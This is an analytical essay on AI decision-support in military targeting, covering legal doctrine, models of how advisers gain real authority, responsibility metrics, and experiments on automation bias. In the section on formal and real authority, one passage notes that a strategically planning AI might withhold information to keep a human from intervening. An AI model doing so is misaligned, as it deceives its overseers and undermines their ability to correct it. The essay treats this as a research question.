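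Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, reject the "perceived benignity" of these systems. Their case study is the reported Israeli use of such software since October 2023. They argue that the software contributes to identifying, selecting and nominating targets, and that this can constrain or even exclude human involvement in legally significant decisions. If so, much of the decision is made before a general formally approves it.

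Their case rests on reports about one army, but another part of Article 57 also supports their argument. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least. A general who sees only the targets that the software ranked high can't compare them with those it ranked low. If the software recommends a warehouse beside a row of houses, verifying the warehouse, however carefully, won't reveal whether an ammunition store in open country would have served just as well.

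Some critics would therefore treat the software more like a weapon. Klaudia Klonowska argued in a 2022 article that the legal review states must give new weapons should extend to some decision-support systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American policy institute CSIS, proposes treating the software that fuses sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. That could bring it under the testing rules of US Directive 3000.09. Tan's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) favors updating the existing definitions instead.

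These proposals would catch some errors before an army used the software. They would be less useful against careless approval, since a review at the time of purchase can't show how tired staff will treat the thousandth flag. They also need a limit on which tools they cover, because maps and weather forecasts contribute to strikes too. A workable limit might depend on how heavily people rely on a tool's output.

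### A credit score as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union drew such a line in December 2023, in a case about a loan (C-634/21). SCHUFA, a German company, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused a woman credit after receiving her score. She asked SCHUFA about the data behind the score, but the company described its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy.

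EU data-protection law gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that affects them significantly. SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company, argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender decided, much as a maker of targeting software might. The EU Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when granting or refusing a contract. The Court read "decision" broadly and relied on the German court's finding that too low a score leads to a refusal in almost all cases.

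The judges also considered what would follow if only the refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how the score was produced, and nobody would owe the applicant an explanation. The same could happen at the warehouse if the general can explain the signature but not the score, and the software's developers can explain the score but have no part in the strike.

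The SCHUFA ruling has no legal force in targeting. EU data-protection law doesn't govern military operations of this kind, and it protects data about people, not buildings such as the warehouse. Its remedies make little sense in war, where nobody can contest a target listing before the strike. The Court did not define "strongly". The case also concerned a lender, which may refuse almost anyone, whereas a commander has a legal duty to verify targets. If the reasoning were carelessly applied to targeting, it could encourage commanders to claim that the software had decided. The Court did not intend this, since it added duties for SCHUFA without relieving the lender of its own.

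The judges' method does carry over. They considered what lenders did with the scores as well as the lender's formal right to refuse. An inquiry into the warehouse strike could establish from the rules and the signatures that the general was responsible, but it would need other evidence to learn whether the specialist had opened the photograph, or whether anyone on the board would have dared to disagree with a score of 0.87.

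## Models of when the adviser makes the decision

In the SCHUFA case, the German court found that too low a score almost always led to a refusal. Looking for a similar pattern in the warehouse strike, by counting how often reviewers approved what the software recommended, would reveal little. Three models, from statistics, economics and information theory, show why, and what an inquiry would need to measure instead. The models can't establish what happened at any real headquarters, but they show how much of a decision can pass to an adviser while the rules and signatures stay the same. All numbers in the examples are invented unless a named study supplies them.

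### Error filtering

Suppose software recommends 1,000 buildings for attack and 100 of the recommendations are wrong. A careful reviewer rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones and, by mistake, 5 percent of the right ones. That leaves 20 wrong buildings and 855 right ones, so 2.3 percent of the 875 approved buildings are wrong. Another reviewer rejects 10 percent of the recommendations at random, without examining them. On average, that leaves 90 wrong buildings among 900, or 10 percent, the same error rate as before the review.

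The careful reviewer agrees 87.5 percent of the time and the random reviewer 90 percent, so an inquiry could not tell from the agreement rate which kind of review took place.

Let w be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Then:

agreement rate = 1 − wc − (1 − w)f

error rate after review = w(1 − c) / [w(1 − c) + (1 − w)(1 − f)]

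Review lowers the error rate only if c is larger than f. The agreement rate combines c and f, but it depends mostly on f because nine in ten recommendations in this example are right.

Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the ability to tell two things apart from a general tendency to say yes. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases in which a person at first disagreed with an AI system. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit, and accepting wrong advice counts as a false alarm. The gap between the two rates, in standard deviations, is the person's sensitivity, a measure of how well they distinguish good advice from bad. The careful reviewer accepts 95 percent of the right recommendations and 20 percent of the wrong ones, which gives a sensitivity of about 2.5. The random reviewer accepts 90 percent of both and has a sensitivity of zero. *Effective Human Oversight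 of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to human oversight in general.

Calculating c and f requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and standard damage assessment products don't include that information. The error rate among approvals in one campaign may also mislead in the next, because it depends on the share of recommendations that are wrong. If 300 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the same careful reviewer would approve 725, and 60 of those, or 8.3 percent, would be errors. The model assumes that the reviewer's rates stay fixed, although a person who has just seen 200 correct recommendations in a row may look less closely at the next. It also gives a mistaken strike on an empty shed the same weight as one on an occupied apartment block.

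### A record that everyone uses

Now suppose that 60 of the 100 errors come from an old register that lists furniture depots as ammunition stores, and that the careful reviewer checks the software against the same register. All 60 match the register, so the reviewer approves them. (This ignores the few that the reviewer might reject for unrelated reasons.) The reviewer still catches 32 of the other 40 errors.

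| Reviewer | Approved | Wrong among them | Agreement rate | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 875 | 20 | 87.5% | 2.3% |
| Random | 900 | 90 | 90% | 10% |
| Careful, with the faulty register | 923 | 68 | 92.3% | 7.4% |

The reviewer is as diligent as before, but the error rate has tripled. Adding reviewers who use the same register hardly helps. A second would reduce the errors from 68 to about 62 and a third to just over 60, but no number of reviewers could bring them below 60. Each would also reject another 5 percent of the right buildings, so the third reviewer would raise the error rate from 7.0 to 7.3 percent. The databases that confirmed the Chinese embassy's old address in Belgrade failed in this way, and an outdated record also contributed to the strike on Minab, in Iran.

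Chang and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Agent Screening*, prove a general version of this limit. In their model, AI agents screen items for a human assessor and know each item only through one shared description, such as an entry in the register. Suppose that 94 percent of the buildings listed as ammunition stores really are ammunition stores. However many agents there are, and however their verdicts are combined, the result will be wrong about at least 6 percent of the listed buildings. The agents would also agree and disagree in the same pattern if only 6 percent of the listings were right. The proof doesn't depend on the agents being machines, so it also applies to an analyst, a lawyer and a general who have all read the same entry.

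Agreement among advisers is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem holds that a majority becomes more reliable as a panel grows, provided that the members judge independently and each is right more often than not. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate how often such a panel should visibly disagree. With 20 independent advisers who are each right 90 percent of the time, the majority is almost certain to be right, but at least two advisers will dissent in about 61 percent of cases.

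The same reasoning gives a rough test of whether members of a validation board judge independently. Four independent members who are each right 80 percent of the time would be unanimous in about 41 percent of cases. If a real board is unanimous on 98 of 100 targets, the cases may be easy or the members unusually good, but the members may also be relying on one source. Sasahara and colleagues call a shortage of disagreement a "dissent deficit", and treat it as evidence of dependence only after allowing for easy questions and unequal ability.

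A more direct test is to check a random sample of approved targets against independent evidence. In a sample of 200, a force would expect to find about five errors after careful review and about 20 after random review, a difference that chance would rarely hide. It would need a separate sample to learn what the software had missed. In an example from Chang and Zhang, three AI reviewers pass 200 of 1,000 academic papers to human experts, who accept 120. Nobody has read the other 800, so the AI reviewers could have found anywhere from 13 to 100 percent of the acceptable papers. In targeting, the unreviewed sites would include the ammunition store in open country that the software ranked low.

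### Formal and real authority

The models so far don't explain why a reviewer checks well or badly. Economists have explained why a sensible superior might choose not to check at all. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, model a superior with the right to decide and an adviser who proposes projects. At first neither can tell the projects apart, and some are bad enough that neither would pick one at random. The superior has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability e. Each can raise their own probability by working harder, but the extra effort is a burden.

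The superior and the adviser don't want exactly the same thing. The superior gets B from their own favourite project and, on average, αB from the adviser's favourite, where α is between 0 and 1 and measures how far the superior can trust the adviser's choice. The adviser gets b from their own favourite and, on average, βb from the superior's.

A superior who has learned the values picks the best project and has no need of the adviser. A superior who hasn't learned them accepts whatever the adviser proposes, because αB is better than nothing. If neither has learned anything, they do nothing. The expected payoffs are therefore:

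superior: EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of the superior's effort

adviser: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − the cost of the adviser's effort

The adviser's proposal determines the decision with probability (1 − E)e. This probability is the adviser's real authority, although the superior holds all the formal authority. If e is 0.95, the proposal determines the decision in 9.5 percent of cases when E is 0.9 and in 85.5 percent when E is 0.1.

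A longer list is enough to move a general from one figure to the other, even if the general's rank, powers and diligence stay the same. Suppose the general has time to examine nine targets properly in a morning. With ten targets on the list, E is 0.9, and the adviser's proposal decides the outcome for roughly one of them. With 90 targets, E is 0.1, and the proposal decides the outcome for roughly 77.

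How much this matters to the superior depends on α. If B is 1 and α is 0.9, reducing E from 0.9 to 0.1 lowers the superior's expected payoff, before the cost of effort, only from about 0.99 to 0.87. If α is 0.5, the same reduction lowers it from about 0.95 to 0.53. A superior can therefore reasonably save time by accepting proposals unread when the adviser is good and wants the same things as the superior.

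A better adviser also gives the superior less reason to check. In the model, the superior keeps investigating until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − αe)B, which shrinks as the adviser improves. Suppose the burden of effort E is BE²/2 and α is 0.9. If the adviser is informed half the time, the superior chooses an E of 0.55, and the adviser decides 22.5 percent of cases. If the adviser is informed 95 percent of the time, E falls to about 0.15 and the adviser's share rises to 81 percent.

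Urgency also makes a superior more likely to accept the adviser's choice without studying it. Aghion and Tirole consider a product that will sell only until a better one replaces it, so every day of study costs a day of sales. Suppose the superior's favourite version would earn 100 a day and the adviser's 90, and each day of study has a 10 percent chance of revealing the favourite. Another day of study costs 90 and offers a one-in-ten chance of earning an extra 10 on every remaining day, so it pays only if more than 90 days remain. A lorry-mounted missile launcher may be gone in minutes, so by the same reasoning an officer who trusts the software would sign at once.

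Adding superiors does not always lead to better checking. If several superiors share the benefit of a good decision, each has a reason to leave the checking to the others. Aghion and Tirole find that the group may end up less informed than a single superior would be, unless each extra hour of checking is much harder for one person than the hour before. For example, an imagery specialist, a lawyer and a board might each assume that someone else had looked at the photograph.

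Aghion and Tirole had in mind a self-interested human adviser, who works harder when the superior interferes less because there is little point in perfecting a proposal that the superior will probably overrule. A company may therefore benefit when bosses are too busy to interfere. This argument for light supervision does not apply to a classifier, which has no motivation to lose when a general checks its work.

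*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, by Athey, Bryan and Gans, models an organization that wants its staff to keep learning about the choices before them. Such an organization is more likely to leave decisions with people and to invest less in making the AI reliable. An account by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2020) likens the danger of inattentive staff to falling "asleep at the wheel". The model may also apply to people who work beside a targeting classifier. Making targeting software less reliable to keep reviewers attentive would be hard to defend, but giving them real power to reject a target fits the same logic.

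α also has a different source when the adviser is software. An ambitious officer may favour a target that will look good in a report, while a classifier's choices depend on what its engineers trained it to find. A classifier trained on ammunition stores takes no account of the night shift unless somebody included it. More capable systems could resemble the human adviser more closely. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that an AI that plans strategically would have to consider what the human knows, and so might have a reason to withhold information that could lead the human to intervene.

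The model's most doubtful assumption for targeting is that the adviser's preferred option is always better than doing nothing. A strike on a furniture depot is much worse than no strike. If 10 percent of recommendations are wrong, even a crude calculation justifies signing them unread only when the harm from a wrong strike is less than nine times the benefit of a right one. The law also requires feasible checks, whatever the result of that calculation. Aghion and Tirole acknowledge the problem in a footnote. If some projects do harm and the adviser has evidence that the superior can verify, an uninformed superior can refuse to sign until the adviser has ruled out the harmful ones. A general who can't study 90 targets could still demand a recent photograph of each loading dock. A score of 0.87 wouldn't be enough, because the general can't verify it.

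The model also understates the adviser's influence because it assumes that a superior who is informed knows the value of every project, including those the adviser never mentioned. A general who investigates a recommended warehouse learns only about that warehouse. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) makes the related point that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options, even if managers keep the final sign-off.

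Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority partly by how often superiors overrule their advisers, but they warn that advisers stop making proposals they expect superiors to reject. Similarly, if engineers retrain software on past approvals, reviewers could approve more of its recommendations because it has learned what they accept, even if it has not become more accurate.

### The human share of a decision

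Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to express the person's contribution as a single number. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, which a journal published in final form in 2020, use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. For a set of outcomes with probabilities p, entropy is H = −Σ p log₂ p. Their general formula is:

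Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Z is the action that the person and the machine finally produce together. The Y terms are the machine's measurements, its analysis and the action it selects. The bar means "given", so the top line is the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine did. Where the machine only classifies an object and a person has the last word, the formula reduces to:

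Resp(Z) = H(X | Y) / H(X) = [H(X, Y) − H(Y)] / H(X)

Here X is the person's choice and Y is the machine's classification. Suppose the machine recommends attack in half the cases and people follow it 95 percent of the time, whether or not it recommends attack. People also attack in half the cases, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the machine's output is known, 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the person's choice remain, so the human share is about 0.29. The share is 0.08 if people follow the machine 99 percent of the time and 0 if they always follow it.

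Douer and Meyer apply the formula to a weapon whose operator can overrule its classification of a target. They assume a rational operator who knows how good the machine is and has information independent of the machine's. The operator's share falls below 20 percent if the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and is close to zero if the machine is more than three times as good. A rational operator with a much better machine should nearly always follow it, so requiring a person in the loop may add very little.

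They also find that the share is the same whether the operator must act to permit an attack or only to stop one, because the information flows in the same way. But their model leaves out time, so it doesn't account for the danger that an inattentive monitor will let an attack go ahead.

#### Disagreement at random

The score depends only on how predictable the person's choices are, so a person can raise it by choosing at random. Suppose the machine examines 1,000 objects and recommends attacking 500, and it is wrong about 50 of those and 50 of the rest. One reviewer reverses exactly those 100 errors. Another reverses 100 recommendations at random, which corrects about ten errors and creates about 90 new ones, leaving about 180. Both reviewers depart from the machine 10 percent of the time, and both score about 0.47. A third person who always followed the machine would score 0 but leave 100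 errors, about 80 fewer than the random reviewer.

A low score can mislead in the opposite way. If the machine were perfect and a conscientious reviewer checked every object from scratch, the two would always agree and the reviewer would score 0, the same as someone who approved everything unread. The score also depends on which cases are counted. If an army counted only the buildings that the software recommended for attack, the machine's output would never vary, so it could not help predict the reviewer's choice. Anyone who rejected even one building would score 1, the maximum.

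Douer and Meyer tested the measure with 60 students in a second paper, *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). The students judged whether factory items were defective from the length of a rectangle on a screen, with a red or green light as advice. Some had rectangles that were hard to tell apart and a light that was much more accurate than they were. By the formula, these students should have contributed about 12 percent, but they contributed 46 percent. They also did worse than the light alone would have, because they overrated their own judgment. A force that tried to raise this score could select more wrong targets.

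#### Why the score is not moral responsibility

Douer and Meyer separate this causal share from a person's assigned duties, legal liability and moral responsibility. A general who signs 1,000 targets unread has a causal share of 0 and may deserve more blame than one who tried to check and failed. If a score of 0 excused the general, officers could escape blame by paying less attention. Aghion and Tirole mention a legal trend toward holding a parent company more liable when it supervises fewer activities, because it then has more real control. Applied to strikes, such a rule would similarly favour commanders who took on too many targets to check.

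The entropy score is also an average over many decisions, so it can't be used to judge one strike. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew. In the paper's example, an alarm alone implies a 72 percent chance of danger, while the operator's observation alone implies 1 percent. Together they imply 8 percent, and nearly 80 percent of the information comes from the operator. Ignoring the alarm is entirely reasonable, even though the danger turns out to be real.

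These measures come closer to what an inquiry into the warehouse would need, but they judge the person only on what they knew. If the general had only the software's score and made a reasonable bet on it, the signature could count as fully reasonable even though a drone was free that afternoon. *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) instead compares what happened with an alternative, and treats an action as blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely than the alternative would have. If careful review leaves 2.3 percent of approved targets wrong and random review leaves 10 percent, a force that chooses random review adds 7.7 percentage points to the error rate among approved targets. The method also takes account of what each party should have known, and assigns some responsibility to whoever designed the rule for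 sending cases to a human.

Their framework assigns less blame for choosing a riskier method when it saves resources. That may suit essay grading, one of their case studies, but it is harder to accept when saving staff time puts other people's lives at greater risk.

### The time budget

Reviewing 1,000 recommendations at 30 minutes each takes 500 staff-hours, or five days for ten reviewers working ten-hour days. At 20 seconds each, it takes under six staff-hours, or about half an hour for the same team. Twenty seconds is enough to read a label and a score but hardly enough to find a new photograph, so a reviewer working at that speed will mostly see information the software has already processed.

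Suppose a force has 100 staff-hours to review this list, a fifth of what full review requires. It could spend six minutes on each building. If this caught 40 percent of the errors, 60 would remain. It could instead give 200 randomly chosen buildings the full 30 minutes and approve the rest without review, which would catch 16 errors and leave 84. Or it could consider only 200 buildings and give each the full 30 minutes. About four wrong buildings would then remain among 175 approvals, but the force would have far fewer targets to attack.

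Even if every reviewer worked equally hard under all three plans, the number of wrong buildings on the final list would depend mostly on how many recommendations were processed and how many people were assigned to them. The person who makes those two decisions may never see a target folder.

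## Experiments and field data on people who receive machine advice

Experiments can measure how many wrong recommendations a reviewer catches in six minutes, or in 20 seconds. Psychologists began running similar experiments in the 1990s, mostly in cockpit simulators, because computers were already advising airline pilots. They found that people who have a computer aid look at their other instruments less.

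### A cockpit with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compares people's errors in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended actions. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for an experiment of this design. Eighty students each flew eight trials of about eight minutes. They steered with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in the red. Half of them also had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and the map were always right.

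Each student met 100 such events. The aid gave no alert on six of them and a wrong instruction on another six.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events where the aid worked | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Missed events, of the 6 without an alert | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.9 | none given |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

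Over the whole session, the aided students came out five events ahead of the unaided students, but they did much worse on the events where the aid failed. Only one aided student followed none of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. Skitka and colleagues reported in 1999 that people without an aid outperformed people with one, but in the NASA figures this is true only of the events where the aid failed.

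Too much trust doesn't explain these errors well. On average, the aided students thought the aid's instructions were correct about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent. Yet they followed two-thirds of its wrong instructions, even though a gauge on the same screen contradicted them. They also showed no sign of putting the attention they saved to better use, since they steered no more accurately than the unaided students.

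The figures also allow a rough estimate of how often an aid can fail before it stops helping. People using the aid responded correctly to about 11 more of the 88 events it handled properly and about six fewer of the 12 it got wrong. If they kept behaving the same way, an aid that failed on about 20 percent of events would lose them as many correct responses as it gained. They might not, since a worse aid could keep them more alert. The estimate also counts every event equally, which is more reasonable for a student's button-pressing task than for the decisions of a crew over a town.

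This aid was a simple program on a 1990s desktop computer, and the experimenters planted its errors. It had little in common with a modern image classifier except that it was usually right. Later researchers found that people made the same two errors with very different machines, and much of their work was about what the machine should tell people.

### Showing the situation or proposing an action

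*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work a machine can do into four stages. In information acquisition, the machine gathers and filters data, for example by choosing which satellite images to show the warehouse analyst. In information analysis, it combines the data into an assessment, such as "ammunition store, 0.87". In decision and action selection, it proposes what to do, such as "strike at three in the morning with a small bomb". In action implementation, it carries out the chosen action. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a machine can make a diagnosis on its own and leave the choice of treatment entirely to a doctor.

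A recommendation to strike belongs to action selection, but targeting software blurs the boundary between assessment and recommendation. If an assessment that a warehouse holds ammunition appears on a screen headed "targets", it becomes a proposal to attack the warehouse.

An early study, *Status or recommendation* (Crocoll and Coury, 1990), compared two kinds of output from an aid that sometimes erred. Participants used the aid to identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. Some received information about the aircraft, and others received a recommendation. The aid's errors hurt performance more among participants who had only the recommendation.

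Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, repeated the comparison with 27 pilots, who flew 20 simulated approaches in which ice formed on the aircraft. Ice on the wing or the tail can make an aircraft stall, but the two require nearly opposite responses. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that reported the icing, and nine had a command display that showed them how to respond. Both displays helped when their output was accurate. When it was inaccurate, pilots performed worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

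Of these early experiments, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, most closely resembles the work of a targeting cell. Eighteen people played a simulation in which they paired enemy units with friendly units that could attack them. One form of automation organized the information, and three others recommended pairings in different ways. When the automation was right 80 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy more with all three kinds of recommendation than with the information display. When it was right only 60 percent of the time, its errors reduced accuracy with both the recommendations and the information display.

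The samples are small, but the results agree. A person who sees an assessment still has to work out what to do and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit, whereas someone who receives a recommendation can skip that step. *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), a review centred on health care, also lists giving people information instead of a recommendation among the things that reduce the bias. Giving information doesn't remove the bias, though. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots flew worse with a wrong status display than with none, and the words "ammunition store" in a general's folder are also a status display.

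In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that compared more and less automated systems. They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and computed how well that ranking matched people's performance, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (exactly matched). People tended to perform better with more automation while it worked (0.51, from 16 experiments) and worse when it broke down and they had to take over (−0.34, from nine). For the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also selected actions, the figures were 0.68 while the automation worked and −0.90 when it broke down.

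That −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Judging by the individual results that Onnasch and colleagues list, only two of the six experiments measured what happened after a breakdown. Breakdown also differs from bad advice, because an analyst whose screen goes dark knows something is wrong, but one whose screen labels a furniture depot as an ammunition store does not. For targeting, the three direct comparisons of wrong information with wrong recommendations are therefore better evidence than the larger analysis.

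The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt that anyone can deduce performance in a complex workplace from experiments of this kind. They agree with the sociologist Charles Perrow that simple and complex systems differ in kind, not just in degree. A targeting staff, with its boards, delegations and deadlines, is complex. Their objection is a good reason not to borrow a number from the laboratory, such as an expected rate of missed errors. It is a weaker reason to doubt the direction of the effect, which appeared in both novices and working pilots.

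### Why checking lapses

Checking advice takes work, and people who already have an answer have less reason to do it. In an experiment on electronic prescribing, fewer participants opened the relevant drug references when the software gave them incorrect advice than when they had no software. Participants who spent a smaller share of their time on the references more often followed bad alerts and more often missed dangers that the software hadn't flagged.

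In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the evidence and found automation bias in people doing a single task, although researchers had thought it mainly affected people juggling several, as Skitka's students were. The single tasks typically involved diagnosis, where answers are complicated to check, rather than monitoring gauges. An imagery specialist with no other task could therefore still be at risk, because confirming what is inside a warehouse takes a new photograph, a source in the town or a long look at the traffic. Lyell and Coiera also warn that few of the studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control group, so the size of the effect is less certain than its existence.

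A machine's good record makes people less watchful, because they learn that their checks are usually unnecessary. In Skitka's experiment, students with an automated aid missed far more of the events it failed to flag than students who had to monitor without one. Better software makes fewer errors in total, but people have stopped expecting the ones that remain.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by wrong machine advice. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists wrong suggestions, supposedly from an AI system, about what mammograms showed. The suggestions made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate.

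Software that explains itself might seem to solve the problem, because a specialist could then check the reasoning instead of the warehouse. Romeo and Conti (2026), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies published between 2015 and April 2025. They conclude that explanations may make a system more acceptable to its users but are often not enough to make decisions more accurate or reduce the bias. What did reduce people's complacency about wrong recommendations was making more effort to verify them. (Ways of getting people to make that effort, such as forced delays, are a separate matter.)

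Language models can write fluent explanations for wrong answers as well as right ones. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong* (Si and colleagues, 2024) compared people who checked factual claims using search results with people who used explanations written by ChatGPT. Those who used the explanations were faster and about as accurate overall, but they tended to believe explanations that were wrong.

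People can also fail to benefit from excellent advice. Andrew Bean and colleagues ran a randomized trial, published in 2026, in which 1,298 people in Britain read short medical scenarios and tried to identify a condition that might explain them. Language models from 2024, which were far less capable than newer ones, named a relevant condition in about 95 percent of cases when given the scenarios directly. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35 percent of cases, no better than a control group using its usual methods. Some left out relevant details when they described the scenario to the model, and some didn't take up a correct suggestion. A test of the models alone would have missed this loss, because it happened in the conversations between people and models. An army that tests a targeting assistant without the analysts who will use it could miss the same kind of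 problem.

### Blame, and the bail judges of Kentucky

Effort and vigilance explain why people don't look at the facts, but not why a recommendation would change the decision of someone who already has them. An economist used an American bail reform to study that question in real decisions.

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant must pay money to leave jail before trial. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a Kentucky man, Keith White, who couldn't pay $7,500 and spent 83 days in jail. Kentucky officials score the risk that a defendant will fail to appear in court or be arrested again. In 2011 they used a checklist of up to 24 points. An officer phoned the judge, described the case and could mention whether the risk was low, moderate or high, and the judge decided within minutes.

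On 8 June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges not require money from low- or moderate-risk defendants. It made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same. Judges could reject the recommendation by giving a short reason, such as "flight risk".

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2025) used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of the information behind it. The data cover about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. Before the law, judges released 31 percent of low- and moderate-risk defendants without money bail. Afterwards, that rate rose by 15 percentage points more than the rate for high-risk defendants, a difference equal to about half the original 31 percent.

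This comparison is flawed because the law also made it compulsory to discuss the risk level, so some judges may have been responding to information they had previously gone without. To correct for this, Albright estimated how often judges had already been using the risk labels by comparing their decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. The recommendation was the same on both sides, so any jump in decisions there had to come from the label. The jump was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases (7.9 / 9.9).

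Albright then compared defendants on either side of the boundary between moderate and high risk, where the recommendation did change. Defendants with 13 points received the lenient recommendation and those with 14 didn't, although their predicted risk was nearly the same. After the law, the gap in leniency between them grew by 6.2 percentage points. Between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage points remain after subtracting the part that judges' new use of the risk labels could explain. Judges released 16 percent of defendants with 14 points, so the recommendation alone raised leniency for these marginal cases by 30 to 40 percent.

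A simpler test supports the same conclusion. The label "low risk" gave judges almost no new information about people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, but the rate of lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66 percent.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation changed what a mistake would cost the judge. In simplified form, a judge in Albright's model requires money when

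P(misconduct if released) × blame for releasing > P(jail if money is required) × cost of jailing

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a defendant has a 20 percent chance of misconduct, for which the judge would suffer 10 units of blame. Requiring money has a 50 percent chance of keeping the defendant in jail, which the judge weighs at 3 units. The expected blame is 2 units and the expected weight of jailing is 1.5, so the judge requires money. If the law shifts some of the blame away from the judge, leaving 6 units, the expected blame drops to 1.2 and the judge releases the defendant without requiring money, even though the judge's estimate of the risk is still 20 percent.

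The data fit this account but include no direct observation of blame. The recommendation came from a law, not just from software, so judges may have deferred to the legislature because they thought it had a right to set policy. Or they may have followed the recommendation because that was easier than giving a reason for refusing it. Albright does quote people who talk about cover from blame, including a school therapist on the difficulty of ignoring software that rates a patient as high risk: "you're just going to let them go?"

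According to *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow an algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, and returned to normal shortly afterwards. This had little visible effect on defendants' misconduct. The judges may have wanted protection from blame, or they may be harsher before elections with or without an algorithm.

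Albright discusses two other field studies that also suggest recommendations influence officials' decisions. Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012) showed that when officials miscalculated the sentence that guidelines recommended, the error affected the actual sentence. Hausman (2024) found that US immigration officers' release rates fell by half after their software stopped recommending release, although the software's risk predictions changed at the same time.

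In Kentucky, a low agreement rate would also have been misleading. Even after the law, judges followed the recommendation in only 46 percent of the cases it covered (31 percent plus 15 percentage points). Investigators who looked only at agreement might have concluded that judges were ignoring the recommendation, when it had changed thousands of decisions.

A recommendation can have a large effect on decisions without having a large effect on outcomes. A brief published by the American Constitution Society (2018) on reforms in Kentucky and Virginia concluded that risk tools had little or no effect on incarceration rates, and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Part of the disagreement with Albright is probably that Albright measured the first bail decision, not the number of people in jail. The variation among judges also matters, because an average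 can hide some who always agree with the recommendation and others who never do.

Blame might work in the opposite direction in war. A judge who releases the wrong person can end up in the newspapers, while nobody can discover that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. An officer who rejects a flag on a missile launcher will hear about it if the launcher fires, but one who approves a strike on a furniture depot may never hear about the mistake, because standard damage assessment doesn't check whether the identification was right. If officers respond to blame as Albright thinks judges do, a recommendation to strike makes approval safer for the officer even though it doesn't make the identification more certain.

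### When following is reasonable

People who are less accurate than a machine should follow its advice most of the time, so a high rate of agreement with a very accurate machine may not be a sign of bias.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), a preregistered experiment, gave participants an AI adviser that was right on 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode it on 30.5 percent of trials, rejecting correct advice on 20.8 percent and wrong advice on 9.7 percent. Even if every override of wrong advice had led to the right answer, they would have been right on only 64 percent of trials, compared with 75 percent if they had accepted all the advice. Correct advice made up 68 percent of what they overrode, compared with the 75 percent expected from overriding at random, so they were only slightly better than chance at judging when to disagree.

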